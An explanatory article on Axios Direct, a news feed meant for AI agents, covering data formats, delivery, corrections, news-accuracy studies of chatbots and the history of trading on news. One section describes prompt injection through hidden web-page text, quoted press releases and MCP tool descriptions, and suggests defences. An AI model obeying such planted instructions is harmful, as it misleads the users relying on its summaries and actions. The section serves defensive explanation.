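Markdown formats text with much less markup. A number sign at the start of a line marks a heading, and asterisks around a word make it bold. In Markdown, the Pellwick story would be the headline, the byline, the time and the 240 words, plus a few of these marks.

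A structured record contains only the main facts, split into labelled fields. For this story it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| ID and version | deal-0412, version 1 |
| Buyer | Harrow Foods |
| Target | Pellwick |
| Price | 2,400,000,000 US dollars |
| Stage | In talks |
| Sourcing | Two people familiar with the talks |
| Published | 1 December 2026, 9:02 a.m. Eastern |
| Correction | None |
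| Full story | Link |

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. In English, 100 tokens make about 75 words. AI companies usually charge by the token, and a model can take in only a limited number at once.

HTML uses a lot of tokens. PPC Land's *Cloudflare cuts AI token costs by 80% with markdown conversion* gives an example from Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites. One of Cloudflare's blog posts took 16,180 tokens in HTML and 3,150 in Markdown, so about 13,000 tokens were for code and the parts of the page around the article. If the page with the Pellwick story had the same number of extra tokens, the three forms would compare roughly as follows. The costs use OpenAI's 2025 price for text sent to GPT-5, $1.25 per million tokens.

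| Form | Approximate tokens | Cost to process |
|---|---|---|
| HTML page | 13,400 | 1.7 cents |
| Markdown | 400 | 0.05 cents |
| Structured record | 150 | 0.02 cents |

Short items gain the most from a clean format, because the menus take up the same space whether the story has 200 words or 2,000. A fund whose agent read 1,000 such stories a day would save about $16 a day by switching from HTML to Markdown, or nearly $6,000 a year.

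But the fund wouldn't need Axios Direct for that. Free software can strip out the HTML before the model receives the page. Cloudflare also converts pages to Markdown when an agent requests it, for any site on its network that turns the option on. A publisher that wants to charge for a feed has to offer something besides clean text, such as speed or reliable fields.

Axios hasn't said whether reporters will fill in those fields or software will extract them from finished stories, though its April memo said every piece of content it publishes still needs "a human touch". If software put Pellwick in the buyer field by mistake, a customer's agent would have little reason to doubt it. Records also leave out details that don't fit the fields above, such as a story's explanation that a lawsuit against Pellwick could end the talks. Sending the record and the Markdown text together would supply the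 missing details and use only about 550 tokens.

### From the newsroom to the answer

Once the record exists, the customer's software can get it in two ways. With polling, the software checks the publisher's server for new records at regular intervals. If it checks once a minute, it gets the record of the Pellwick talks 30 seconds late on average and a minute late at worst. With push, the publisher's server sends the record to an address the customer has registered, usually within seconds. Push is faster, but the customer can miss a record if its server is down at that moment, so a careful customer would also poll occasionally to catch missed records.

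Frequent polling also costs more if the publisher charges per query, as the trade news publisher Industry Dive has done. According to Media Operator's *Industry Dive's Foray Into Generative AI Content Licensing*, developers got 500 requests free, and prices ran from $20 for 5,000 requests to $100 a month for 30,000. Software that polls once a minute would need more than 30,000 requests a month.

The publisher's server checks the customer's identity before it sends anything. The customer's software sends a secret key, and the server looks up what the contract allows, perhaps the merger feed but not the policy feed, or records but not full articles. The publisher cancels the key when the contract ends.

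An agent can also query the publisher directly through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic first published for connecting AI agents to outside data and tools. The Audiencers contrasts MCP with a traditional API, which a developer has to study and connect by hand. An MCP server describes each tool it offers and the inputs the tool needs, and the LLM can work from that description. If a fund manager asks about Pellwick, the agent might find a tool for searching deals, enter the company's name and get the record back.

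Publishers that adopt MCP can keep their APIs. Burhan Hamid, a former chief technology officer of Time, described MCP to Digiday as "middleware" that lets agents work with existing APIs. CJR suggests that queries through tools like MCP could also show publishers who their users are and what interests them.

An investment firm may not want the publisher to see its agent's searches. If the agent searches for Pellwick six times in one morning, the publisher's log shows that the firm is interested in Pellwick, and this publisher employs reporters who cover takeovers. With a push feed, the firm would receive every record and search its own copy, so Axios wouldn't see the searches. Push also suits alerts better, since an agent can't query a server about a deal it has no information about. MCP better suits a subscriber with a personal agent, occasional questions and no server to store the news on.

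However the record arrives, the agent's software puts it into the model's context, the text the model can use while it writes its answer. If a question names a company, the software may be able to find the right record just by matching the name. For a vaguer question, such as which food companies might be for sale, it may compare lists of numbers that represent the meanings of the question and each stored item. The model might then write that, according to Axios, Harrow Foods is in talks to buy Pellwick for $2.4 billion, and add the link from the record. Ordinary software can check that the link belongs to a record the model received, but checking that the sentence agrees with the record is harder.

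### How do corrections reach the customer?

At 9:40, Axios learns that the price is $2.1 billion. It sends the record again with the same ID, the new price, a version number of 2 and a note in the correction field. The customer's software finds the old record by its ID and replaces it. An agent that looks up the deal at 9:41 gets the right price, even though the model hasn't changed.

This works only if the customer's software requests changed items as well as new ones. It also doesn't correct text the agent has already written. If the agent wrote a memo at 9:15, the memo still has the wrong price, and an agent that keeps notes on its own work may repeat that price later. To find such memos, a customer has to log which version of each record its agent used.

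A trained model is much harder to correct. Suppose a company has trained its own model on a batch of stories that includes the first version. Training blends each story into the model's internal numbers, so there is no entry for Pellwick to overwrite. The company could train the model further on the corrected story, but the model might still give the old price when someone phrases the question differently. Supplying the current record through retrieval would be more reliable.

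Retrieval can pick up corrections to an old archive in the same way. According to Digiday, the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has digitized and tagged five decades of its reporting and serves it through APIs to customers that include finance companies. If AP corrects an item in the archive, the next query can return the corrected text.

### What People Inc. has built

The magazine publisher People Inc. has used several of these methods. It first let some AI partners crawl its website, which means their software visited and copied the pages. Later it put articles in Amazon S3 buckets, which are storage folders on Amazon's servers. This made it better able to send updates and retract material. It is now developing APIs that supply the article in Markdown, along with details such as the author and publication date, according to *People Inc. builds custom APIs for AI agents* (Abu-Fadel,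 2026).

Jon Roberts, the company's chief innovation officer, told a Digiday event in London that when an agent reads an HTML page, "90% of the content is junk meant for a browser to read". He called sending an agent the full HTML header "abuse". Abu-Fadel gives no measurement behind the 90% figure, but it's plausible. The Cloudflare post was about 80 percent code and surrounding material, and the much shorter Pellwick story would be about 97 percent.

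That overstates the harm, since many AI systems already remove the extra material from a page before the model receives it. Extra tokens also cost money without necessarily making the answer wrong. The author and dates, which Roberts called "trust signals", may do more for accuracy, because when two articles give different prices, the dates show which is newer. People Inc. is adding publication and update dates to the content in its own AI tools, and plans to use what it learns when it designs access for outside partners.

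Roberts said the work was still evolving. Digiday didn't report which AI companies might use the APIs, what they would pay or when the APIs would be widely available. The best documented case shows how a large publisher thinks it should supply text to agents, but includes no evidence yet that answers have improved.

### Do agents work better with a cleaner source?

The closest thing to a direct test is a study of online shopping, *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025). The researchers built four simulated shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents the same 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor or ordering the cheapest suitable product. They ran each type of agent with GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.

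The HTML agent clicked through the shops' web pages. The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) agent searched an index of the same pages, with the code and menus removed by software. The MCP agent called search and checkout tools that each shop provided, and each shop returned results in its own format. The last agent sent questions in ordinary language through NLWeb, an interface built on MCP, and received records with the same field names from every shop.

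The table shows the averages per task. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an agent misses a correct product or adds a wrong one.

| Agent | F1 | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.67 | 241,136 | $0.52 | 291 seconds |
| RAG | 0.77 | 46,667 | $0.10 | 50 seconds |
| MCP | 0.75 | 139,569 | $0.27 | 62 seconds |
| NLWeb | 0.76 | 71,214 | $0.10 | 53 seconds |

The three agents that avoided web pages were about five times faster than the one that used them and scored roughly ten points higher. For Axios, the comparison among those three matters more. The RAG agent, which had only cleaned-up text from ordinary pages, did as well as the agents that received structured records and cost no more. A fund that can already collect and clean web pages might therefore gain little accuracy from labelled fields. It would still need access to the pages, and Pro Deals is behind a paywall.

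The benefit also depended on the question. When the task named exactly what to find, HTML scored 0.77 and the others 0.90 or more. On vague requests, such as a compact keyboard for working remotely, HTML scored 0.63, ahead of RAG and MCP. GPT-5 did better on such requests with HTML (0.78) than with MCP (0.65), though it took more than ten minutes per task instead of two. If this carries over to news, a feed would help most with specific questions like "Has anyone bid for Pellwick?" and least with vague ones like "Which snack makers look vulnerable?"

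GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 still made mistakes when they worked with clean data instead of HTML. Steiner and colleagues found that many of these were near misses, such as a pair of memory sticks instead of a single one with the same capacity. The agents also sometimes treated "more than" as "equal to". The MCP and NLWeb agents returned more wrong products than the RAG agent.

Steiner and colleagues suggest a simple check on prices and other attributes before the agent answers. This may be the best argument for structured data, because if the price is in its own field, ordinary software can pick out every deal above $2 billion and the LLM doesn't have to compare numbers.

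The models in this test date from 2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Shops are also easier to search than the news in one respect, because a product's specifications rarely change within a day.

### How accurate are AI systems on the news?

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, reports one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They also asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 of the answers.

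The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of answers. The most common problem was poor sourcing, found in 31 percent of answers, which included links that didn't support the claim and answers with no sources at all. Twenty percent of answers had significant problems with accuracy. Gemini raised the overall figure, because 76 percent of its answers had significant problems, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the other assistants. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem had fallen from 51 to 37 percent in about six months.

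The assistants had particular trouble with facts that change. When asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, they gave answers with significant problems 47 percent of the time, even excluding sourcing problems. Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. In another answer, it named Francis as the current pope and also gave the date of his death.

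The EBU was still citing the 45 percent figure in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). By then the figure was more than a year old, and the free products it covered had changed a good deal.

A newer test gives a better picture of what models can do when they search the web. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned stories from six regional BBC services, taken on each of 14 days in February 2026, into 2,100 multiple-choice questions. They gave each question to six models with web search, usually within a day of the story's publication. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 percent correctly, Grok 4 95.0 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7 percent, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4 percent and GPT-5 85.0 percent. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, answered 69.0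 percent correctly.

Multiple-choice scores overstate the models' accuracy, because the right answer is always among the options. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test for one day without the options, average accuracy fell from about 87 to about 70 percent. Turning off web search lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points, which shows how much the models depend on retrieval for recent news.

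They also put small false facts into some questions. Models that had scored 88 to 96 percent on normal questions fell to between 19 and 70 percent, and the worst accepted the false fact 64 percent of the time. An investor who misremembered a story could easily do the same by asking why Harrow Foods had withdrawn its offer. The "in talks" field would give the model a reason to question the claim, but the model would still have to use it.

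Chatbots did better in an August 2026 test by NPR, the American public radio network, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the two organizations gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. These results are compatible with the February ones, because a chatbot can often find published fact-checks of well-known propaganda but not of one reader's mistake about a merger.

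*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tests whether chatbots answer consistently. Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive topics. But some gave old information as current or did not reflect a change in a policy or figure.

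### Which of these errors could a feed fix?

Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 wrong answers from the main test by cause, using three AI models as judges. At least two of the three agreed in about 91 percent of cases, so the shares are approximate. The last column below is an inference from how feeds work and wasn't part of the test.

| What went wrong | Share of errors | Could a feed help? |
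|---|---|---|
| The model found no suitable source | 38.8% | Yes, if the publisher covered the story |
| It found a related source with different details | 32.7% | Often |
| It had the answer but returned it in the wrong format | 9.2% | No |
| It overrode the source with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% | No |
| It attached a fact to the wrong person, company or place | 4.5% | Sometimes, with clear fields |
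| It misread the right source | 3.3% | Rarely |
| It confused dates or used old information | 1.8% | Sometimes, with times and version numbers |
| It dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% | Sometimes, with a field for the stage |

The first two causes account for 71.5 percent of the errors. If a feed removed all of those errors, the overall error rate on these multiple-choice questions would fall from 11.9 percent to 3.4 percent.

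No real feed would do that well. The questions ranged from peace talks to a car crash in Kanpur, and a feed contains only what its publisher reports. Axios could help with questions about American mergers but not Indian road accidents. Even when a feed supplied the right record, the model would still get some questions wrong by misreading it.

This test also treated whatever the BBC article reported as the right answer. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service reported 7 percent, but models answered from English sources that gave 10 to 12 percent. With a BBC feed, the models would have answered 7 percent and been marked correct, but that would not have shown which figure was more accurate. Similarly, if Axios reports $2.4 billion for Pellwick and a rival reports $2.1 billion, an agent that reads only the Axios feed will give Axios's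 figure, whether or not it is right.

Fields can do little to prevent errors that a model makes when it already has a good source. The EBU and BBC journalists found a clear example in an answer about American tariffs. Gemini cited a White House page and wrote that the tariffs applied to goods including "fentanyl-related items". The page described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to stop fentanyl trafficking. Gemini had found the right document, so a cleaner copy would probably not have helped much.

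Nobody appears to have published a test in which the same model answers the same news questions with and without a publisher's feed. A fund could run one during a trial by having its agent answer questions about the last hundred deals Axios reported, first from the open web and then from the feed, and counting the errors and the minutes of delay. If the model already gets more than 90 percent of such questions right, the difference in speed might be larger than the difference in accuracy.

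### Can a feed carry hidden instructions?

An LLM receives both its user's request and the text it retrieves as tokens, and it doesn't always distinguish between them. An attacker can exploit this by placing an instruction in text that an agent is likely to fetch, which is called prompt injection. For example, a web page about Pellwick might include an instruction for AI systems to leave out the lawsuit, written in white on a white background where a person wouldn't notice it. An agent that followed the instruction would give the fund manager a misleading summary, and one with access to email or a trading account could do more damage. Converting the page to Markdown removes the scripts but may keep the instruction, which then looks like the rest of the text.

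A closed feed makes such attacks harder. If the connection is encrypted and the customer's software checks that each record comes from Axios, an outsider can't easily insert text in transit. Strict fields also help, because a price field that accepts only a number can't contain an instruction.

But outside text can still get in through the newsroom. Reporters quote press releases and social media posts, and an instruction inside a quote would reach customers with Axios's name on it. Someone who stole an editor's password could reach every customer's agent at once. With MCP, the model also reads the tool descriptions, so someone who hacked the server could hide instructions there.

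Most agents also use more than one source, and the login protects only the Axios one. If the fund's agent gets the record from Axios and then opens Pellwick's own website, an instruction on that site can affect how the agent handles both the record and the site.

Some instructions in a feed could be legitimate. CJR describes Skill.md, another open tool from Anthropic, which publishers can use to tell agents how to present their work, such as by attributing quotes clearly. A customer would want its agent to follow that kind of instruction from Axios but ignore any instruction in a press release that Axios quotes, although both would come through the same authenticated connection. It is safer for the customer to limit what the agent can do without a person's approval, whatever it has read.

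## What happens when software acts on news?

Jacquelyn Cameron expects the first Axios Direct customers to "take an action" on what they receive. The idea goes back to at least 2007, when Tech Monitor described a Dow Jones feed that would let computer programs "take action on breaking news in milliseconds".

### News for trading programs

Reuters launched NewsScope Real-Time, a feed of tagged news, in December 2006, along with an archive, according to WatersTechnology's *Algo News Feeds Evolve, Seek Traction*. The Dow Jones feed followed on 2 April 2007, according to *Dow Jones develops news feed for automated trading and analysis*. It put economic indicators and company earnings into labelled fields and came with more than three years of past items for testing trading rules. Bloomberg also sells machine-readable news.

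Programs can use simple rules to trade on numbers in fields. If economists expect unemployment of 4.5 percent and the field contains 4.9, a program can sell at once. A story about a lawsuit is harder to use, so some companies began to score the text. Dow Jones launched such a service with RavenPack, a Spanish technology company, according to WatersTechnology's *Dow Jones Launches News Analytics for Algo Trading*. Early methods were crude. The software tagged individual words, ranked each as good or bad, and added up the ranks, according to Fortune's *Tweet Retreat* (2013). LSEG, which now sells Reuters news to financial firms, scores each story for sentiment, relevance (how much it concerns a given company) and novelty.

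Some early buyers wanted the feeds for warnings rather than for trading. Ryan Terpstra of Thomson Financial News told The Trade (2007) that investment banks used the feeds to manage risk, and that an alert might lead a customer to suspend a trading program. A fund could let an AI agent suspend a program with much less worry than it could let one buy shares.

An agent can do more with a story than the older software could, but it's also harder to predict than a rule about unemployment.

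### How much is a head start worth?

The effect of such software is hard to measure because prices would move after important news anyway. Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) got around this in *First to "Read" the News* by using RavenPack's mistakes.

RavenPack scored each Dow Jones article within about 300 milliseconds and rated its relevance to each company from 0 to 100. Prices reacted to articles that scored 90 or more, but not to the rest. RavenPack later improved its software and ran the new version on old articles, so the researchers could see which ones had originally gone out to traders with the wrong score.

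The study covered 321,912 article-company pairs from April 2009 to September 2012. The new version rated all of these articles as relevant, but the old version had missed some. When the old version had also rated an article as relevant, more of the two-minute price move came in the first five seconds than when it had missed the article. The difference was 1.3 percentage points, or about a tenth of the average share. Nobody can read an article and trade on it in five seconds, so software must have caused the difference.

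The share of the two-minute move that came within ten seconds rose from 28.4 percent before RavenPack's launch to 35.7 percent afterward, but this advantage had disappeared one minute into the move.

Von Beschwitz and colleagues also looked at articles that the old version had wrongly rated as relevant. Prices first moved as they would after relevant news, began to turn back after about 30 seconds, and had lost most of the move after two minutes. The reversal is clear in the averages but wasn't statistically significant in the regression, which included few such articles. In the final version of the study, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) call these distortions small and say prices corrected quickly. Trading also became more expensive in the first seconds after a relevant article, which reduced the fastest buyers' gains.

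Axios probably can't beat companies that have competed over milliseconds for twenty years, but it can offer exclusive news. Every news agency gets the unemployment figure at the same moment. If an Axios reporter learns that Harrow Foods is in talks to buy Pellwick (the invented deal from the previous section), nobody else can report it until Axios does or they find their own sources.

That exclusivity belongs to Axios, though, not to the fund that buys the feed. All the feed's customers presumably get the story at the same time, and rival publishers can repeat it within minutes. If Pellwick's shares trade on a stock exchange, a customer may have only seconds before the price moves, unless Axios sends the feed ahead of its newsletters.

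A scoop about a private company stays useful for longer, because there is no share price to react. KKR and Warburg Pincus, both Pro Deals clients, buy whole companies and may spend months on a purchase. They might respond to news of the talks by phoning Pellwick's owners that afternoon. They would pay for that news, but it would hardly matter whether it took one second or one minute to arrive.

### Can language models make money from news?

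An early study by Alejandro Lopez-Lira and Yuehua Tang found that ChatGPT's reading of headlines predicted stock returns. But for news released overnight, much of the price move came before the market opened, and only an insider or someone with early access could have profited from it. Trading on the smaller move after the opening stopped being profitable once buying and selling together cost 0.2 percent.

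That summary comes from *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026), which reports a stricter test. The researchers fixed their methods in advance, then had models read news about large US companies in the S&P 500 at 9:15 each morning, 15 minutes before trading opened. The test covered January to July 2026. For each day, they ranked the stocks by the model's forecast and by actual price change, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, with 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect match.

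Three commercial models scored 0.074 to 0.077 against the overnight move and about zero against the move after the opening. Some of the overnight move had already happened by 9:15, so the overnight scores don't measure prediction alone. A model that Dehkordi and colleagues trained themselves scored 0.065 against the whole day's move in late 2025, but only 0.020 in the 2026 test. None of their planned trading strategies held up after costs and a correction for the number of strategies tried.

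In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) let agents run a portfolio instead of making single forecasts. In 91 runs with six models, no agent earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investing styles would explain. Two of the models also traded without headlines and earned just as much.

Wang shows how easily a test can make a losing trading rule look profitable. The rule bought a stock after a headline about good results and bet against it after a headline about bad ones. With headlines matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so the test traded on them at prices from before the news. With the correct publication times, the rule lost 0.067 percent per trade. A fund that tests Axios Direct on old stories would need each story's publication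 time to the minute.

A model may also know from its training data what happened after an old news story. Wang (2026), in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna only a company's stock symbol and the dates around an earnings report. The model predicted the direction of the share price correctly 59.2 percent of the time for reports before the end of its training data and 53.3 percent for later ones. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) similarly reports that a model's answers to a pure recall question predicted returns by themselves. Hiding names and dates doesn't solve the problem. When Dehkordi and colleagues removed them from the news, commercial models still picked the right company out of four in 62 to 74 percent of cases, compared with 28 percent for a guess based only on how much news each company had. The fund would therefore have to limit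 its test to stories published after its model's training data ended.

A feed of deal scoops could still be valuable to a trader. The tests used widely available news about large companies, and the trading agents had to wait for the next market opening. Wang's models were also small or mid-sized, not the strongest available. But the tests give a fund little reason to assume that software that reads public news better will earn more. If Axios Direct has trading value, it probably comes from reporting that others don't have.

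### United Airlines, 2008

On Monday, 8 September 2008, shares in United Airlines' parent company fell as low as $3, from $12.30 the previous Friday, because of a six-year-old article. The article was a Chicago Tribune report on United's 2002 bankruptcy filing, from which the airline had recovered by 2006. It was still on the website of the South Florida Sun-Sentinel, a newspaper with the same owner as the Tribune.

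Several accounts together show how the article reached investors. In *Update on United Airlines story*, Cohen (2008) explained Google's part. The Los Angeles Times article *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* followed the story from Google to Bloomberg, and ABC7 New York reported when it reached Bloomberg. The last column of the table is an inference.

| When (Eastern time) | What happened | What could have stopped it |
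|---|---|---|
| Early Sunday | The article appeared on the Sun-Sentinel's list of popular business stories | A rule that kept old articles off the list |
| Sunday, 1:36 a.m. | Google's software found the link. The article had no date, but the page around it had Sunday's, so Google News listed the story as new | A publication date on the article itself |
| Monday morning | A reporter for an investment newsletter searched for "bankruptcy 2008" and found the article | A call to United, or a look at court records |
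| Monday, 10:43 a.m. | The reporter posted a summary to Bloomberg's terminals | A check by Bloomberg on items from outside suppliers |
| Monday, about 10:55 to 11:08 a.m. | Investors sold until Nasdaq, the stock exchange, halted trading | A search for any statement by United |

The newsletter's reporter found the article and believed the date on the page, so there was a human being in the chain, although the Los Angeles Times editorial *United it fell* argued that having one would have prevented all this. The reporter lacked a second source, and United would have been easy to reach. The company denied the story as soon as it saw the headline, and a correction appeared four minutes after the original, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United’s shares plunge 76% on bogus bankruptcy report* (2008).

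United's shares stayed low long after the mistake was corrected. They closed 11.2 percent down that day, and shares in four other big airlines lost between a quarter and a third of their value at their lowest points. Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2011), in *How Well Do Financial Markets Separate News from Noise?*, estimated what United's shares would have been worth without the false report. The actual price didn't catch up with that estimate until the seventh day.

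### The Associated Press tweet, 2013

At 1:07 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account to announce falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. In three minutes, the S&P 500 lost $136.5 billion in value and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by almost 1 percent, according to Reuters' *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*. The Associated Press (2013) issued its denial at 1:12, and prices recovered.

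The first chance to stop the hackers came before the tweet. AP staff had received a convincing fake email less than an hour earlier, and security experts had urged Twitter for years to require a second proof of identity at login. After the tweet, anyone with access to AP's news wire could have checked the story there. DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* (2013) notes that the message never appeared on the wire, so a trader or program that required the same story there before acting would not have acted.

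Trading programs probably didn't start the fall, though people were quick to blame them. Eric Hunsader, whose firm Nanex studied the trades, told Fortune that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. That is very slow for such software, so Hunsader thought people had sold first and programs had followed the falling prices. About 20 percent of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. A program that follows prices can lose money on false news without processing it, and a better news feed wouldn't help unless the program checked the feed before following the price.

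### When "in talks" becomes "will buy"

A more recent mistake began on 7 April 2025, when a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, if Trump would consider a 90-day pause in tariffs. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide, according to Fortune (2025). Social media posts turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause. Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) described an 8 percent swing in stocks in about half an hour.

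Deal news is full of such conditional wording. Kenneth Ahern and Denis Sosyura studied 2,142 articles about 501 takeover rumors from 2000 to 2011. Only a third of the rumors (167) led to an official offer within a year, according to Roush (2014) in *Rumors, accuracy and the M&A beat*. Ahern and Sosyura's paper, *Rumor Has It*, found that investors first paid too much for the target company's shares, and the price then fell back.

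Suppose Pellwick's shares cost $20 and a news story says Harrow is discussing an offer of $26 a share. If one such story in three leads to a purchase at $26, and the shares otherwise go back to $20, a share is worth $22 after the story. An agent that treats the purchase as certain might pay almost $26, nearly $4 too much.

The chance for Pellwick would be better than one in three, because the story mentions a price and possible bidders. Ahern and Sosyura found that accurate stories were more likely to include those details, as well as advanced negotiations. Such details fit easily into fields, but fields leave out the ambiguous language that less accurate stories tended to use. A record with a buyer, a target and a price could therefore make a weak rumor look as solid as a strong one.

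A fund could have ordinary software check the stage field and block any purchase based on a deal that is still "in talks", whatever the agent concludes. It could also make the agent read the full story before recommending a trade.

### What if every customer's agent does the same thing?

A feed sends the same record to many customers at once, and their agents may respond alike. In Wang's portfolio test, the five of six models that traded more than a few times all bought the stocks with the most positive news. Funds that use models from different AI companies might therefore still make similar trades.

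If twenty agents try to buy Pellwick shares in the same few seconds, the first may pay $20 and the last $25. If Axios then corrects the story, all twenty may try to sell. Axios Direct probably has few customers, and they would hardly move the price of a company like Apple, but they could move the price of a small company whose shares seldom trade. A fund can protect itself with a price limit. An agent allowed to pay no more than $22 would miss the purchase if others pushed the price higher.

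### Who pays for a mistake?

In 2008, the investors who sold United shares bore the losses, because Nasdaq reviewed the trades and let all of them stand, with no right of appeal. United blamed the Sun-Sentinel, the newspaper's owner blamed Google, and Google pointed to the newspaper's page. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, citing the New York Times, said in *Bungling of old United Airlines bankruptcy story prompts debate* that the publisher probably didn't need to worry about a libel suit.

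A paid feed's contract could settle in advance who is responsible for losses. Suppliers of financial information usually refuse responsibility for trading losses, and Axios would have good reason to do the same. If a fund overpaid by $4 a share for a million Pellwick shares, it would lose $4 million, about 38 times the $105,000 annual fee in the invented pricing example. Axios couldn't insure its customers against losses of that size at that price.

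Axios could still take responsibility for what it controls. It could promise to send corrections within a certain time, and refund part of the fee if it fails. The promise should also cover mistakes in the fields. The fund decides whether its agent may trade, how much it may spend and who has to approve an order. It also has duties to its own clients, who are unlikely to be satisfied if it blames the agent. To find out who made a mistake, both sides would need a log of the record Axios sent, the version the agent used and the order that followed.

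### Is a paid feed safer than the open web?

Axios can make a good case from these incidents. The United story came from a web search, and the White House story came from AP's hacked Twitter account while AP's own wire remained accurate. An agent that could act only on dated records from a publisher it had verified would have ignored both the old article and the tweet.

But paid services have passed on mistakes too. The United headline reached investors through Bloomberg's terminals, because Bloomberg carried items from outside suppliers alongside its own reporting. The fake AP tweet also appeared there. According to PolitiFact, in 2025 the business channel CNBC put the unconfirmed tariff headline on screen, and Reuters published a story based on CNBC and later withdrew it. A feed's safety depends on how carefully the publisher checks everything in it, including what it repeats from others.

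A second source would have stopped both the United and the AP mistakes, but an exclusive story has no second source when it comes out. If Axios relies on two unnamed people for the Pellwick story, the fund has to trust Axios or wait. Waiting does a private equity firm little harm, but a trader who waits loses most of the head start, although the studies suggest that this head start is often too short to be worth much. A fund could have its agent alert the manager as soon as the Axios record arrives, and allow a trade only after Pellwick or Harrow confirms the talks or another newsroom confirms them through its own reporting.

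## How does Axios Direct differ from other ways of selling news to AI companies?

Under a licensing deal, OpenAI pays Axios for stated uses of its journalism. The deal had been running for 20 months when Cameron described Axios Direct in Florida, so the new feeds have to offer buyers something they can't already get from ChatGPT.

### The OpenAI contract

Under a deal Axios (2025) reported on 15 January 2025, OpenAI pays for the first three years of new Axios newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville, Alabama. OpenAI already had contracts with many publishers, but this was the first to fund newsrooms. In 2026 the two companies added nine more newsletters, for a total of thirteen. CJR reports that Axios employees also get free credits for OpenAI's business software.

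In return, ChatGPT can answer questions from Axios's reporting, with quotes, summaries and links that credit Axios. OpenAI can also train its models on Axios articles. According to CJR, this permission covers Axios's free published coverage, while Press Gazette mentions only Axios Local. Neither mentions the paid Pro newsletters.

The links are probably worth less now than when Axios signed. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) reports that at first, publishers with AI deals got many more clicks from AI products than publishers without deals. By the last quarter of 2025, this advantage had almost vanished, and click rates from AI products had fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

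The amount OpenAI pays is confidential. VandeHei called it "significant", according to Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025), and Murphy told CJR that it covers the cost of starting up in each place, including staff and technology. Reporters' pay gives a rough idea of the scale. If each of the thirteen newsletters had one to three reporters, each earning the $65,000 to $125,000 that Axios was advertising in August 2026, their pay would total $0.8 million to $4.9 million a year. The total could be lower, because the reporter CJR profiled writes two of the newsletters alone, but editors and technology would add to the overall cost.

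OpenAI has paid News Corp, a much larger publisher, far more than the estimate for Axios. Their five-year contract is reportedly worth over $250 million, or about $50 million a year, according to *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's grants are closer to the Axios estimate. In July 2026 it promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news organizations, $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits over two years, according to *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (Axios, 2026).

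That article quotes Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, and reports that OpenAI considers its local news deals part of its mission rather than a commercial necessity. But OpenAI also has a commercial interest. Americans send ChatGPT about a million prompts a week about local news, and Adam Cohen wrote for OpenAI in *A Different Path on Local News* that good journalism makes ChatGPT more useful. VandeHei gave CJR a third reason: "They need some wins." OpenAI may therefore be paying partly for goodwill, which an investment firm wouldn't get from buying a feed, so the contract is a poor guide to what Axios could charge a fund.

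### Who objects to the deal?

Matt Pearce, policy director of Rebuild Local News, a coalition representing more than 3,000 newsrooms, told CJR that publishers have a "collective action" problem. A newsroom often does better by accepting an AI company's offer than by suing, but its deal "benefits you but no one else". Brookings similarly found that individual deals go mainly to well-known publishers that could afford to sue, while local newspapers and outlets in languages other than English get almost nothing.

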